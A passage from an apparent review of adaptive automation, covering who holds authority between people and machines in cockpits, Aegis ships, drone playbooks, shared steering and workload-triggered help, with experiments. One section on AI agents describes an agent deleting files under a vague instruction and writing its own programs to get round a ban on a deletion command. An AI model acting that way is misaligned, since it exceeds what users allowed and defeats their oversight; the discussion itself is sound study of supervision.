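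People can also arrange help beforehand, when they have attention to spare. For example, the commander of a ship with the Aegis air-defence system sets the rules for its automatic responses before combat begins. Parasuraman and colleagues note that designers keep these rules few and simple so that the commander can understand their consequences. This answers much of Rouse's objection, because the crew do not have to repeat their instructions under attack.

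But even when a commander arranges help beforehand, the machine still takes the initiative when it detects a missile and starts the response. The commander has consented to a type of action without knowing the specific occasion. Rules made in advance also cover only what somebody foresaw, and the Aegis rules respond to enemy aircraft and missiles however busy the operator is. Parasuraman and colleagues add that even a small set of rules may interact in unexpected ways.

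### Unrequested help takes attention too

Rouse argues that when help waits for a request, the person has to spend effort asking for it, instructing the machine and checking the result. If the machine starts by itself, the person no longer has to ask or instruct, but still has to check the result and also has to make sense of a change they did not request. Machine initiative therefore saves attention only if making sense of the change takes less effort than asking and instructing. Rouse's argument, as he stated it, does not include this added effort.

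Chien and colleagues in the Illinois group reasoned that a pilot would have to monitor the computer because it might fail, and that if it failed often, monitoring it could take longer than doing the tasks. McDaniel, a specialist in fighter cockpits whom Parasuraman and colleagues quote, gives a similar warning. A pilot who is continuously watching an automated function can intervene within about one second of a malfunction. A pilot who is busy with something else needs several seconds to detect the fault, catch up with the situation and decide what to do, and the aircraft may not survive that long. If the function is critical and the automation imperfect, the pilot cannot safely look away, so automating the function frees none of the pilot's attention.

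This means the helper must be dependable enough for the pilot to leave it alone, which is a demanding standard. It does not have to be better than the pilot at the task. Chien and colleagues thought tolerable performance would be enough, because it would let the pilot concentrate on fewer things.

The Illinois group tried to limit the monitoring with three coloured indicators. Green meant the computer was working and predicted no difficulty, so the pilot could ignore the details. Yellow meant it could not finish the job but could hold things steady until the pilot was free. Red meant the pilot was needed immediately. The group admitted that the scheme works only if the computer can accurately assess its own competence. A red light also brings the pilot in after the task has already gone wrong, and Chien and colleagues did not know how the pilot could then take in all the information the computer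 had been using.

Andes and Rouse propose that the machine may take tasks from the person, but only the person may take them back. This rule stops the two from passing a task back and forth like a "hot potato", and it helps people feel in charge. It would need an exception for a machine that fails and has to hand a task back.

A more basic difficulty is that the machine has to judge when a person needs help. Andes and Rouse accept that communicating with an aid can take more effort than the aid saves. The machine can avoid this by guessing what the person intends, but a wrong guess can mean that neither does a task or that both do it. Andes and Rouse write that fully explicit communication is the best policy when the guesses become too uncertain. Rouse's own framework thus makes machine initiative depend on good predictions, a condition that is easy to miss in the 1988 argument.

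Specialists disagreed about when to help. Andes and Rouse asked four experienced designers to specify aids for 42 events in a fighter mission, with one designer working alongside a former Air Force pilot. Each designer was consistent, but the four differed substantially. Two mainly considered the pilot's workload, performance or requests for help, while the other two gave more weight to the task and to what was practical to build.

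### Where the camps overlap

Supporters of adaptive automation generally wanted to keep the pilot in command. Parasuraman and colleagues thought that automation which changes with the demands on the pilot might avoid the boredom, loss of skill and loss of awareness that come with a fixed division of tasks between pilot and machine. Their preliminary recommendations have the system make these changes, rather than leaving them all to the pilot. But they also ask designers to follow a "human-centered philosophy", under which the pilot stays in charge, always knows what the automation is doing and, wherever possible, consents to its actions. They would allow exceptions only for immediate threats to life, and expected these to be rare. They acknowledged that this advice rested largely on "armchair" analysis, because hardly anyone had yet tested adaptive systems.

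Rouse was also less opposed to user control than the 1988 argument suggests. He and Andes advise designers to let users start changes even where the machine normally does so. They cite earlier work by Morris and Rouse as a sign that the whole system may perform better when the user stays in charge of who does what. Given the exceptions that Billings allowed, both camps can accept a machine that keeps an unconscious pilot from hitting the ground and that pilots can switch off.

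The two sides still disagree about the conscious, overloaded pilot whose situation is getting worse but is not yet desperate. Under the Pilot's Associate rule, the machine should ask first, since nothing dire will happen in the next few seconds. Parasuraman and colleagues recognised that asking would add to the pilot's workload. If the pilot is too busy to answer, the machine waits until the danger is grave enough to count as an exception, and by then it may have fewer ways to help.

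## Middle positions: permission given in advance, and control held jointly

One option for the pilot who is conscious but overloaded is to decide in advance what the machine may do. The commander of an Aegis ship already does this, and researchers have since developed more flexible versions. In other designs, the machine proposes an action for the person to approve or veto, or the person and machine operate the same control together.

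### Calling a play

Miller, Funk and colleagues (2002), in *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams*, wanted one person to be able to direct a group of uncrewed combat aircraft. At the time, each uncrewed aircraft in use over Afghanistan reportedly needed four or five controllers, who often used joysticks. A DARPA programme aimed to put one person in charge of five or more aircraft. One person cannot steer that many by joystick, especially while piloting another aircraft.

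Miller and colleagues borrowed their solution from team sports. When a quarterback calls a play, the other players know its goal and which moves they can make, so the quarterback can control the team without directing every step. This works because the team agreed on what each play means during training, when they had time to talk.

The software version stores the agreed meanings in a task model, which breaks each mission the aircraft can fly into smaller tasks and gives their order and the alternative ways of doing them. The commander gives instructions in terms of these tasks, and a planning program uses the same model to turn the instructions into a full plan.

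Miller and colleagues work through a mission called Airfield Denial, for a team of simulated uncrewed F-16 fighters:

1. The commander selects Airfield Denial from the three missions on offer. The task model already specifies a flight in, an attack and a flight out, with the option of suppressing air defences before or during the attack.
2. The commander marks the target, the home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point on a map. The software insists on these four items.
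3. The commander picks the aircraft or leaves the choice to the planner.
4. If there is time, the commander adds detail, for example by having the aircraft fly in dispersed rather than in formation, fixing points on the route, or forbidding the use of some resource. The menus can leave out options that earlier choices have made impossible.
5. The commander presses a button marked "Finish Plan". The planner fills in everything still open while obeying the commander's instructions. If it cannot, it reports why, for instance because the target is too far away for the fuel on board.
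6. During the flight, another program adjusts the plan from moment to moment and passes commands to the flight controls.

A commander in a hurry could get a workable plan with as few as five selections. This is a good answer to Rouse's stronger claim that anyone with enough attention to instruct an aid could probably do the task unaided. Making five selections takes far less attention than flying a team of aircraft, and the commander can make them before takeoff.

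Miller and colleagues also wanted pilots to be able to call plays in the air. A pilot might tell an uncrewed wingman to "Reconnoiter" an area and leave the route and speed to the machine. A shorter command gives the pilot less control over how the wingman carries it out.

The 2002 prototype only planned missions from the ground, and Miller and colleagues had not yet built a simulation good enough to test whether people did better with the prototype. The five selections therefore show how short an instruction can be, but not that a commander under fire could keep track of what the aircraft then did.

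### Permissions by task and by resource

A play settles what the machine should do, but not how much it may do without checking back. In *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, Miller adds a separate setting for this, with seven grades:

- Full: the machine plans and acts without reporting.
- Inform: it acts freely but has to report what it did.
- Override: it goes ahead unless the person steps in.
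- Approval: it waits for a yes before acting.
- Recommend: it suggests a plan, and the person decides who carries it out.
- Monitor: it only comments on what the person is doing.
- None: the person has not delegated the task.

This resembles Sheridan and Verplank's scale in reverse, but here each part of a task can have its own grade. Miller's example is a play for photographing a target from the air. The machine might need approval to take an aircraft, have full authority over the route, and be allowed only to recommend how to take the picture. Resources can have grades too. An army company's machine might use the company's own drone freely but need permission to use one that belongs to the battalion. Standing policy can also cap the grade for certain tasks. If the rules of engagement require a human to approve every weapons release, no play can give the machine more than Approval for that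 step.

When permissions are this detailed, it makes little sense to ask whether the person or the machine has final authority over the whole mission, because the commander can let the machine decide routes while keeping the final decision on weapons.

Delegation also partly addresses Billings's complaint that a machine with fixed limits puts its designer in command, because the person who will run the mission sets the permissions and can change them for the next one. But designers still write the plays and the planner, so some of their decisions remain hidden inside a command like "Reconnoiter".

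### Workload, predictability and competence

Miller and Parasuraman developed the playbook further in *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation* (2007), where they argue that delegation can improve performance while keeping the user's workload manageable. They accept that it also has a drawback. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* summarises their trade-off as less predictability when the machine starts changes by itself and more work for the person who has to start them otherwise.

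The machine's competence also matters. A supervisor can give a capable subordinate just a goal, but has to give a weaker one detailed instructions and check the results. A more competent machine therefore saves more work for the same instruction. It also makes more of the decisions, so it has more chances to surprise the person. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies report on research needs for the US military, cites a 2005 suggestion by Miller and colleagues that designers may need to mix human-initiated and machine-initiated changes, depending on workload, competence and predictability.

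Calhoun (2022), in *Adaptable (Not Adaptive) Automation*, favours letting the person initiate changes in automation. In the reviewed studies that compared human-initiated with machine-initiated changes, the human-initiated approach generally did better on workload, task performance and user preference, though Calhoun noted that there were few such studies. A plausible reason, given by the National Academies, is that people who choose a change can prepare for it.

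The workload result fits poorly with Rouse's argument, which implies that having to ask for help makes a busy person busier. Perhaps asking took little effort in these studies, or perhaps unexpected changes took more attention than asking did. But an average over several experiments can also hide the moments that worried Rouse. The National Academies, citing work by Kaber and Riley, note that operators sometimes become too busy to change the level of automation themselves.

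The National Academies cite later experiments with playbooks in which plays lowered workload, including some where the situation was not the one the plays were written for. They also warn that people who give only broad commands may lose awareness of the situation and be slower to notice that they need to intervene. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming* adds that researchers had not yet established whether the benefits of delegation hold under high workload and stress, the conditions Rouse's argument is about.

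Advance permission works least well when something happens that nobody planned for. The playbook's planner handles such events better than fixed rules like those of Aegis because it can combine tasks in new ways, but it still checks only whether the aircraft can achieve the goal with the resources they have. If refugees moved onto the airfield after the commander called Airfield Denial, the planner would not report a problem, because the aircraft could still reach and attack the airfield. Somebody would have to notice that the goal had become a bad one, and the commander, who delegated the mission to attend to other things, might not notice.

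### Asking first, or acting unless stopped

With consent or veto, the operator makes the decision only when the occasion arises. Consent is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale and is known as management by permission, or "management by consent" in studies of pilots. Veto is level 6 and is known as management by exception.

*Automation management strategies* surveyed 206 airline pilots, who strongly preferred management by consent, in which automation needs the pilot's approval before it acts, to both management by exception and full automation. The reason they gave most often was control. Their preference moved towards management by exception when time was short, workload was high or the task was not critical. Experience may have made them cautious, since 78.2 per cent reported that automation had surprised them at some time.

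So the pilots partly agreed with Rouse. They knew they might be too busy to answer, and were more willing in that case to let the machine begin without them. But their answers conflict for emergencies, which are both urgent and critical, because they favoured letting the machine act when a task was urgent and making it ask when the stakes were high. The designers of the Pilot's Associate resolved this by allowing action without consent only where waiting would be disastrous. Many of the surveyed pilots might instead have started with minor chores, where a wrong action does little harm. A system could act without consent in both kinds of case and ask first about everything in between.

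Preferring consent also doesn't guarantee that people can use it well. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) studied when and why this arrangement fails. They had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descents, and examined how time pressure, display design and the type of conflict affected the pilots' ability to make informed decisions about the machine's proposals.

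To give informed consent, a pilot has to understand the proposal, foresee how it will affect the flight and compare that with the current plan. Pressing the button takes a moment, but this thinking may take as much attention as Rouse feared. Under time pressure, a pilot can skip it and still press the button. The machine then has formal permission, and the pilot is responsible for a decision that nobody really reviewed. A clearer display can make the thinking quicker, but the pilot may still not have enough time for it.

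Management by exception has the opposite weakness, since it treats silence as agreement. The machine cannot distinguish a silent pilot who has checked and approved the plan from one who has not seen it. A veto can also come too late. Miller points out that intervening partway through a machine's action may make the system unstable, and that the override grade does not by itself prevent this. A waiting period before the machine acts gives the person a better chance to veto in time, but it delays the help.

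*Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming* recommends combining these arrangements for military robots. Before a mission, operators would set the conditions under which the automation takes over tasks, as they can in the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, a US Army helicopter system that passed simulator and flight tests. During the mission, at least in early versions, the system would ask permission or announce that it will act unless someone overrides it. Specific responses that protect the crew would need no permission. *Teaming with Technology*, a review of research on adaptive automation, finds that people's trust is healthier when they can see why the machine changed something and can quickly reverse the change.

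When something unforeseen happens and the machine proposes a bad action, management by consent is the safer default, because the action does not start if the pilot does nothing. Management by exception is safer if the proposal is good and the pilot is overwhelmed. The designer has to choose without knowing which case will come up, and the choice should depend on how often the machine is right in conditions it was not built for. This is hard to estimate because nobody can list those conditions in advance.

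### Two forces on one steering wheel

Under shared control, the machine helps all the time, so nobody has to ask or answer. For cars, the form researchers have debated most is haptic shared control, which works through touch. Lane-keeping systems that nudge the steering wheel are a simple version. A motor pulls on the wheel, and the driver feels where the computer would steer. The wheel stays connected to the car's direction, so the driver can also feel a disagreement and push back. Researchers have built accelerator pedals on the same principle to help drivers keep their distance from the car in front.

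de Winter and colleagues use a narrow definition of shared control that goes back to work by Abbink. Person and machine must act together on one task that either could, in the right conditions, do alone. A collision warning does not count, because the driver still does all the braking. Neither does the computer that stabilises a fighter aircraft too unstable for any human to fly unaided.

A simple model shows how authority works in such a system. Suppose the driver pulls the wheel towards an angle *d* and the motor pulls it towards an angle *c*, each with a force that grows in proportion to how far the wheel is from that angle. Let *p* be how firmly the driver pulls and *q* how firmly the motor does. If nothing else acts on the wheel, it comes to rest at

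(*pd* + *qc*) / (*p* + *q*).

If the driver lets go, *p* is zero and the wheel turns to *c*. If the driver grips hard, *p* is much larger than *q* and the wheel ends up close to *d*. Control passes smoothly between driver and machine, without a handover or a request. Whether the driver has final authority depends on how large the designer allows *q* to become. The designer can keep *q* low or let it rise as a collision gets closer. Once the driver can no longer overpower the motor, the machine has taken control. Until then, control is shared, as it is with soft protection against dangerous commands.

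In this model, the driver and the motor can also cancel each other out. If an obstacle lies straight ahead, the driver may steer 10 degrees left while the motor steers 10 degrees right. Either would avoid the obstacle, but if both pull equally hard, the wheel stays at zero and the car hits it. This is the Illinois group's problem of two sensible plans that clash, and blending the plans makes it worse. Shared control works best when there is one good answer and the driver and computer differ only slightly about it, as in keeping to the middle of a lane.

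De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink debated shared and traded control in front of their students for ten years before publishing the debate. In traded control, a driver who has been supervising must suddenly drive again when the automation reaches its limits. By 2019, one review had found 129 experiments on how quickly drivers do this. In haptic shared control, the driver steers throughout with the automation's help, so doesn't have to resume driving suddenly. One side of the debate holds that haptic shared control could remedy the main problems of traded control, such as lost awareness, fading skills and drivers who rely on the automation too much or too little.

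Supporters of traded control reply that it is the more promising way to make roads safer. Automatic emergency braking shows its appeal because it leaves the driver alone until a crash is close, and then brakes by itself. De Winter had already objected, in a 2011 article with Dodou, that shared control brings only meagre gains in performance over ordinary driving. Abbink answers that haptic shared control is meant to keep people involved so that they can catch the automation's errors when it suddenly reaches its limits, rather than to improve performance.

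That is a fair answer, but supporters now have to show that drivers who share control rescue the situation more often when the automation fails, and that this outweighs what drivers lose by having to keep steering when it works. Few experiments have compared shared and traded control directly. The three authors agree that shared control is better in surroundings of medium complexity and traded control is better in simple ones. This seems sensible, since in simple surroundings the driver rarely needs to rescue the automation, so constant steering brings little benefit.

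Shared control is a good answer to Rouse for people who are unaware of a danger, but a weak one for people who are overloaded. A driver who has drifted towards the edge of the lane feels the correction without having to notice anything first. But the driver must keep both hands and some attention on the task, so sharing it frees much less capacity than handing it over. A fighter pilot with an engine fire would get more relief from an autopilot. In a situation nobody planned for, the driver has the advantage of already steering, but the motor may be pulling towards an angle that makes no sense, and the driver then has to deal with both the motor and the emergency.

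### AI agents with standing permissions

In 2005, Miller explained delegation by imagining a person who tells a subordinate "Get me to LAX on Monday" and lets them choose the flight, car and hotel. People can now give much the same instruction to an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with many steps, such as arranging travel or changing software. The user of a coding agent can typically choose whether it must ask before each action, or may take only certain kinds of action, or any action, without asking. These settings correspond closely to Miller's grades of authority.

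An instruction in ordinary language is easier to give than a play, but vaguer. In the playbook, the commander and the planner share one definition of Airfield Denial, which limits what the aircraft may do under that name. An instruction such as "tidy up this project" has no agreed limits. The user may have wanted the files reorganised, but the agent might delete those that seem unused. The National Academies noted in 2022 that nobody had yet combined playbooks with advanced AI based on deep learning, the technique behind today's language models, and recommended studying plays as a common language between people and AI systems.

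Permission lists, like military rules, work poorly for unforeseen events, and these will arise more often with an inventive agent. A user might forbid the command that deletes files but allow the agent to write and run its own programs, one of which could delete the files. The user can prevent such harm only by restricting what the agent can reach, for example by giving it a copy of the project, or by thinking of every way the agent could cause it.

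Requiring approval for each step closes that gap in principle, but it brings back the problem with consent that Olson and Sarter investigated. An agent may take hundreds of steps, and a user who has approved a long run of harmless ones has little reason to read the next request closely. Switching to automatic approval moves the user from management by consent to management by exception, which is not always more careless. A user who watches the work and interrupts when it goes wrong may have more control in practice than one who approves a request every few seconds.

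Figures on how people supervise agents are therefore easy to misread. A high rate of automatic approval may mean that users have learned where the agent is reliable, or that they have stopped paying attention. Users may also interrupt rarely because the agent makes few mistakes or because they don't notice them. A researcher could tell these explanations apart only by planting errors, or checking finished work for them, and counting how many the user caught in time to matter.

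An agent can also stop on its own initiative to ask about an unclear instruction. This limits questions to the points where they are most useful and spares the user the rest, much as the Illinois group's yellow light was supposed to spare the pilot. Both depend on the machine recognising when a task is beyond its competence, so an agent that confidently misreads an instruction will not stop to ask about it.

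## Can a machine tell when a person needs help?

A machine that steps in unasked needs a trigger, and the case for letting it do so depends on how well that trigger works. Chu and Rouse's computer at Illinois used a simple trigger, the amount of subsystem work that had piled up. Later designers have tried events in the outside world, measurements of the person, and models that predict how much the person can handle. These triggers differ in which cases they miss and how late they detect that the person needs help.

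### Critical events and the Aegis modes

The simplest trigger is an event that designers have specified in advance, such as a missile coming within a certain range. Parasuraman and colleagues take three versions from a 1985 report by Barnes and Grossman for the US Naval Weapons Center:

- Emergency logic: the machine carries out the whole response, and the pilot neither starts nor approves it.
- Executive logic: the machine takes all the preparatory steps by itself but leaves the final decision to the pilot.
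- Automated-display logic: the machine takes over the less important display work, so that the pilot can concentrate on what matters most.

Inagaki places executive logic at level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale and the other two at level 7 or higher. Inagaki rates even a system that only tidies a display that high because the computer judges what is unimportant, usually without involving the pilot.

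The Aegis air-defence system uses two of these logics. Its "automatic special" mode uses executive logic. An event such as an enemy aircraft reaching a set range triggers this mode, but an operator still has to press the fire button. The fully automated mode, which the 1992 report by Parasuraman and colleagues labels "Armageddon", uses emergency logic. In a third mode, manual, the operator controls everything.

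An event trigger can work as soon as a sensor detects the event, without electrodes or a theory of the human mind. But like the Aegis rules, it doesn't account for how busy the operator is and covers only events that somebody foresaw. It also misses overload that builds up from many small tasks.

These gaps matter little for an automatic ground-collision system, which acts regardless of why the pilot has not. Reading the pilot's state matters more when the pilot is conscious and overloaded but not yet in danger. This is the case on which advocates of human-centred and machine-initiated automation still disagree.

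### Measuring the person

The most direct way to tell whether people are coping is to measure how well they do the job. Software can count errors, missed radio calls and slow responses without special equipment. But performance drops only after the person has needed help for some time. Prinzel (2003), in *Team-Centered Perspective for Adaptive Automation Design*, quotes the psychologist Mark Scerbo's objection that a system that relies on these measures would be "entirely reactive".

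Good performance can also hide overload. Pilots under pressure may keep flying well by working harder and neglecting less important jobs. Designers can therefore have the system monitor a minor task, which is likely to suffer first. David Kaber and Jennifer Riley tried this (in Scerbo and Mouloua, eds., *Automation Technology and Human Performance*, 1999). Their participants had a main control task and a secondary monitoring task, and a decline in the monitoring triggered help with the main task.

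Someone supervising automation may think hard while pressing few buttons, so their performance reveals little about whether they need help. Researchers have therefore tried signals from the body, which are available even when the person does nothing visible. They have measured heart rate, pupil size, eye movements and the brain's electrical activity, which electroencephalography (EEG) records through the scalp. One much-studied EEG signal is the P300, a change in voltage about 300 milliseconds after a person notices something significant. It tends to shrink when other work takes up the person's attention.

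Parasuraman and colleagues say that a measure of workload must be sensitive, meaning that it changes when workload changes, and diagnostic, meaning that it shows what kind of workload is too high. For example, a pilot with too much to look at may still have no difficulty with spoken messages. A machine that detects only "high workload" might take over the radio, which would not help. In 1992 researchers had made more progress on sensitivity than on diagnosis.

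Body signals also respond to things other than workload. A pilot's heart speeds up from fear, heat or physical effort, and pupils widen in dim light. Combining several signals helps the machine rule out some of these causes, but the person has to wear more equipment.

### Predicting overload and inferring intent

A model can predict that a person will need help before anything goes wrong. One kind of model is based on Wickens's multiple resource theory, which holds that two tasks interfere more when they draw on the same mental resource. For example, following a map while listening to the radio is easier than following two conversations. A machine with information about upcoming tasks can use such a model to predict whether they will interfere.

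Another kind of model uses the mathematics of queues. Walden and Rouse (1978) treated the pilot as a single server, like the only cashier in a shop, and the events that need the pilot's attention as customers. Flying the aircraft was a special customer that could take priority over the others whenever the error on the display grew large.

A simpler queue, without the special customer, shows why this is useful. Suppose events arrive at random at an average rate of λ a minute, and the pilot can deal with them at an average rate of μ a minute, with the time for each also varying at random. The average wait before the pilot gets to an event is then

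λ / (μ(μ − λ)) minutes.

If the pilot can handle three events a minute and two arrive, the average wait is 40 seconds. If 2.7 arrive, the average wait settles at three minutes, so about a third more work makes the wait four and a half times as long. The machine can therefore predict trouble from the arrival rate while the pilot still seems to be managing. But the prediction assumes an average pilot, and a better or worse one will handle events at a different rate.

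Intent inferencing is more ambitious, because the program tries to work out what the pilot is doing. Inagaki describes the method of Rouse, Geddes and Curry, which runs as follows:

1. The program compares the pilot's actions with stored scripts for known procedures.
2. If a script fits, the program treats the actions as explained.
3. If none fits, it looks for a plan that would make sense of the actions, given the pilot's known goals. If it finds one, it activates the scripts that belong to that plan.
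4. If it finds no plan either, it passes the actions to an error monitor.

The last step is a weakness in unforeseen emergencies. The crew who used the engines to steer their DC-10 to Sioux City were probably not following any script, and a program of this kind might have treated their best idea as a mistake. The Pilot's Associate used model-based triggers, and Parasuraman and colleagues warn that these are only as good as the theory behind them.

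A more recent proposal for air traffic control is to judge whether controllers need help by the quality of their decisions. IJtsma, Borst and colleagues (2022) tested this with people in a simplified control task in *Evaluation of a Decision-Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support*. A poor decision about one aircraft creates more work later, so a machine that catches it early may prevent overload. But the machine must be able to tell good decisions from bad ones, and it may mistake a sensible but unusual plan for a poor one. IJtsma and colleagues concluded that a more promising direction might be to help controllers put information together and leave all the decisions to them.

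### A measurement loop, step by step

Consider an imaginary drone operator whose machine can take over the job of identifying targets:

1. Signal: sensors record the operator's heartbeat, pupil size and brain activity, and software removes the interference from blinks and movement.
2. Classifier: a program that has learned from recordings of this operator doing easy and hard work turns the latest signals into a score between 0 and 100.
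3. Threshold: the machine treats a score above 70 as overload.
4. Change of control: the machine announces that it is taking over target identification, and does so.
5. Margin: the machine hands the job back only when the score falls below 50.

Without the margin, small fluctuations would make control switch back and forth. Suppose successive scores are 62, 72, 68, 74, 66, 58 and 48. With a single threshold at 70, the machine takes the job at 72, returns it at 68, takes it again at 74 and returns it at 66. With the margin, it takes the job at 72 and keeps it until 48, so control changes twice instead of four times, but the operator waits a little longer to get the job back.

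Feigh and colleagues note that researchers have thought much more about when a machine should start helping than about how long it should help and when it should stop. Accidents in which an autopilot disengaged unexpectedly show that the end of help matters too.

The loop also takes time, because a classifier usually averages its readings over a period to smooth out noise. Suppose the operator's underlying score jumps from 40 to 80 when several targets appear at once. If the machine averages over the past 20 seconds, the average rises by two points a second and takes 15 seconds to reach 70. Averaging over four seconds cuts the delay to three seconds, but it also leaves a fifth as many readings, which more than doubles the random error in the score if the errors are independent. With the same sensors, it is therefore hard to make the trigger both faster and steadier.

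If the machine fails to detect that the operator is overloaded, the operator keeps identifying targets by hand while radio calls go unanswered. An operator who expects help may be worse off than one who never had it, because they lose time waiting for the machine when they could have dropped a less important job. In a false alarm, the machine takes work away from an operator who was coping, and the operator has to make sense of a change they didn't request. Feigh and colleagues describe a system that offers a pilot routine weather updates during an engine failure, when the pilot needs to know the nearest places to land. If false alarms are frequent, people may switch the system off or refuse to buy it, as Air Inter did with the ground proximity warning system.

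False alarms can outnumber correct ones even when the classifier is quite accurate. Suppose the machine checks the operator 1,000 times, and the operator is overloaded at 50 of those checks. If the classifier correctly identifies 90 per cent of both the overloaded and the normal moments, it catches 45 overloads but also raises 95 false alarms, so only about a third of its interventions are justified.

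Designers can reduce false alarms by requiring two triggers to agree, for instance a high score and a run of missed radio calls. If each has the accuracy just described and they err independently, the machine catches about 40 of the 50 overloads and raises fewer than ten false alarms. Four in five interventions are then justified, but the machine misses twice as many overloads as it would with one trigger. Real triggers will probably do less well, since the same conditions may cause both to err. The choice of threshold also depends on whether missed overloads or false alarms do more harm in the task.

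### Does the timing of help matter?

Several experiments have found that people do better with adaptive help than with none, but any help might have had the same effect. To show that measuring a person's state is worthwhile, an experiment has to compare help timed by that state with the same help given at other times.

In a 1997 study by Brian Hilburn and colleagues, military air traffic controllers used a decision aid that worked out good descent paths. The aid was either on all the time or came on only in heavy traffic. According to Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, the aid helped more with workload, as measured by the controllers' pupils and heart rate, when it came on only in heavy traffic. The researchers used these measurements to assess the result, while the traffic level determined when the aid came on. The study is therefore good evidence for a well-chosen event trigger, which may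 require only a count of the aircraft in the sector.

Kaber and Riley triggered help when a person's performance on a minor monitoring task declined, and Inagaki reports that this help improved performance on the main task. Neglect of a minor task is therefore a plausible early sign of overload. The result does not show whether help timed this way works better than help on a fixed schedule.

Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009) tested whether a machine can tell when a person needs help in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*. Sixteen people aged 18 to 28 ran five-minute reconnaissance missions with a simulated drone and ground robot. They identified targets, rerouted the robot around obstacles, answered radio calls, and reported when an icon on a map moved. Halfway through, after four icon movements, the software could turn on automatic identification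 of the drone's targets. It always did so in the static condition, but in the adaptive condition it did so only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the movements. In a third condition, participants got no help.

The results after the halfway point seem to favour adaptive help:

| | No help | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Situation awareness questions answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
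| Workload rating (out of 100) | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

The differences between static and adaptive help were statistically significant for map changes and workload, but not for situation awareness. The rise from 42.9 to 57.8 per cent is a relative improvement of about 35 per cent. The paper's discussion gives 34 per cent, but its results section gives 54 per cent, which does not match its own figures.

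However, the adaptive and static conditions hardly differed. Each participant did four missions in the adaptive condition, and the software withheld help in only four of the 64 total missions, none of them high-workload. In the other 60, participants got the same help at the same moment as in the static condition. Better timing therefore cannot explain the advantage, and it is unclear what does.

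Parasuraman and colleagues also found that adaptive help brought weaker participants level with three who had not needed it. But four map changes are a very small sample. Someone who notices half of all changes in the long run will notice fewer than two out of four about 31 per cent of the time by chance. The software would then classify that person as a poor performer and provide help. By the same reasoning, people who scored well on four changes would probably have done less well on the next few anyway.

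Yoked experiments are a better test of timing. Each participant in one group gets help when their own signals indicate that they need it, and a partner in another group gets help at the same times, whatever the partner's state. Both get the same amount of help and the same number of changes, so only the match between help and need differs.

In one such experiment, 36 people did a tracking task that switched between manual and automatic control. An EEG index of engagement triggered the switches. The index divides the strength of the fast beta waves by the combined strength of the slower alpha and theta waves. When engagement fell, participants had to track by hand, and when it rose, the machine took over. One comparison group got switches in a random order. People whose own brain signals set the timing tracked better and had lower workload than the others. This supports measuring the person,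 although a simple tracking task is very different from flying an aircraft.

Glenn Wilson and Christopher Russell (2007) found something similar in a more complex task, supervising simulated drones. A neural network trained on each participant's own body signals estimated when workload was high and triggered help. This improved performance more than help at random times did. Performance also improved more when the researchers set the difficulty level that warranted help for each person individually instead of using the group average. So the timing of help can matter, at least when the classifier is well fitted to the person.

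### New people and new days

Operational systems have been slower to use such measurements. In a US Army review, *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024) write that pilots often still select automation by hand. They expect sensors that monitor the pilot's body to speed up the development of more advanced systems.

A major obstacle is that a classifier may work well in the session it was trained on and poorly afterwards. If researchers train and test it on different minutes of the same session, it can rely on features that have little to do with workload, such as the exact position of an electrode that morning. A high score within one session is therefore weak evidence of how well the system will work a week later.

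Roy and colleagues reported in 2022 on a competition that tested this directly. The data were EEG recordings from 15 people who did the same cockpit-like tasks at three levels of difficulty, in three sessions a week apart. Eleven teams tried to identify the difficulty level in a session for which their programs had not been given the answers. None reached 60 per cent accuracy, compared with about 33 per cent for guessing. Four teams used deep learning and did no better than chance, perhaps because their programs had fitted the training data too closely. Newer methods and larger datasets may do better, but researchers should judge them by the same kind of test, using days and people that were not in the training data.

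Operators could recalibrate the system at the start of each shift, but this takes time and has to use safe tasks. A classifier calibrated on exercises would then have to recognise a real emergency, in which fear may change the signals as much as workload does.

The same task can leave one pilot with attention to spare and take all of another's. Parasuraman and colleagues pointed out in 1992 that automation designed for an average pilot wastes the skills of a very good one. Measuring each person is meant to solve this, but it works only if the measurement is equally accurate for everyone. A pilot whose heart races early but who flies well under stress would keep losing tasks to the machine unnecessarily.

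Driver monitoring avoids part of the difficulty because a camera can detect when a driver's eyes are closed or have been off the road for several seconds. Either is dangerous at speed whatever the driver's mental workload, so the system does not have to infer much. It can still miss a driver who is looking at the road while thinking about something else. An EU regulation adopted in 2019 requires new cars, in stages, to have systems that warn drowsy and distracted drivers. It requires only a warning, which is sensible because the systems will sometimes be wrong.

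### Objections to being monitored

Inagaki notes that some operators may not welcome sensors that watch them all the time. Besides feeling uncomfortable, they may worry that a record of how often a pilot was tired or overwhelmed could interest an employer, an insurer or a licensing authority. People who fear such uses have a reason to cover the camera or take off the sensor, and the machine then lacks the data it needs to decide when to step in.

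The EU regulation deals with this by keeping the data in the car. The monitoring systems may keep only what they need for their purpose, and nobody may pass the data to third parties. This answers much of the objection for drivers. But if a machine takes control instead of giving a warning, deleting the data would prevent investigators from checking afterwards whether the person had needed help.

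## Experiments comparing human-initiated and machine-initiated help

Rouse's argument leads to a testable prediction. If busy people have too little attention left to ask for help, they should do better when a machine turns the help on than when they must do so themselves, and the gap should widen as the work gets harder. Psychologists have run such comparisons since the early 1990s. Their results conflict, and some of the experiments reviewers cite on this question made a different comparison.

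### Tracking, gauges and fuel

Most of the experiments use some version of the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a computer program from NASA that gives one person several cockpit-like jobs at once. Morrison (1993), in *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program*, collected seven papers from a US Navy research effort that relied heavily on it. A typical version has three jobs:

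- Tracking: a circle drifts around the screen, and the participant uses a joystick to keep it inside a box in the centre.
- Monitoring: the participant presses a key when a green light goes out, a red light comes on or one of four gauges strays too far from its midpoint.
- Fuel management: two tanks drain constantly, and the participant switches pumps on and off to keep each tank near 2,500 gallons. Pumps sometimes fail. Even when they all work, the main supply cannot keep up, so the participant has to plan ahead and draw on other tanks.

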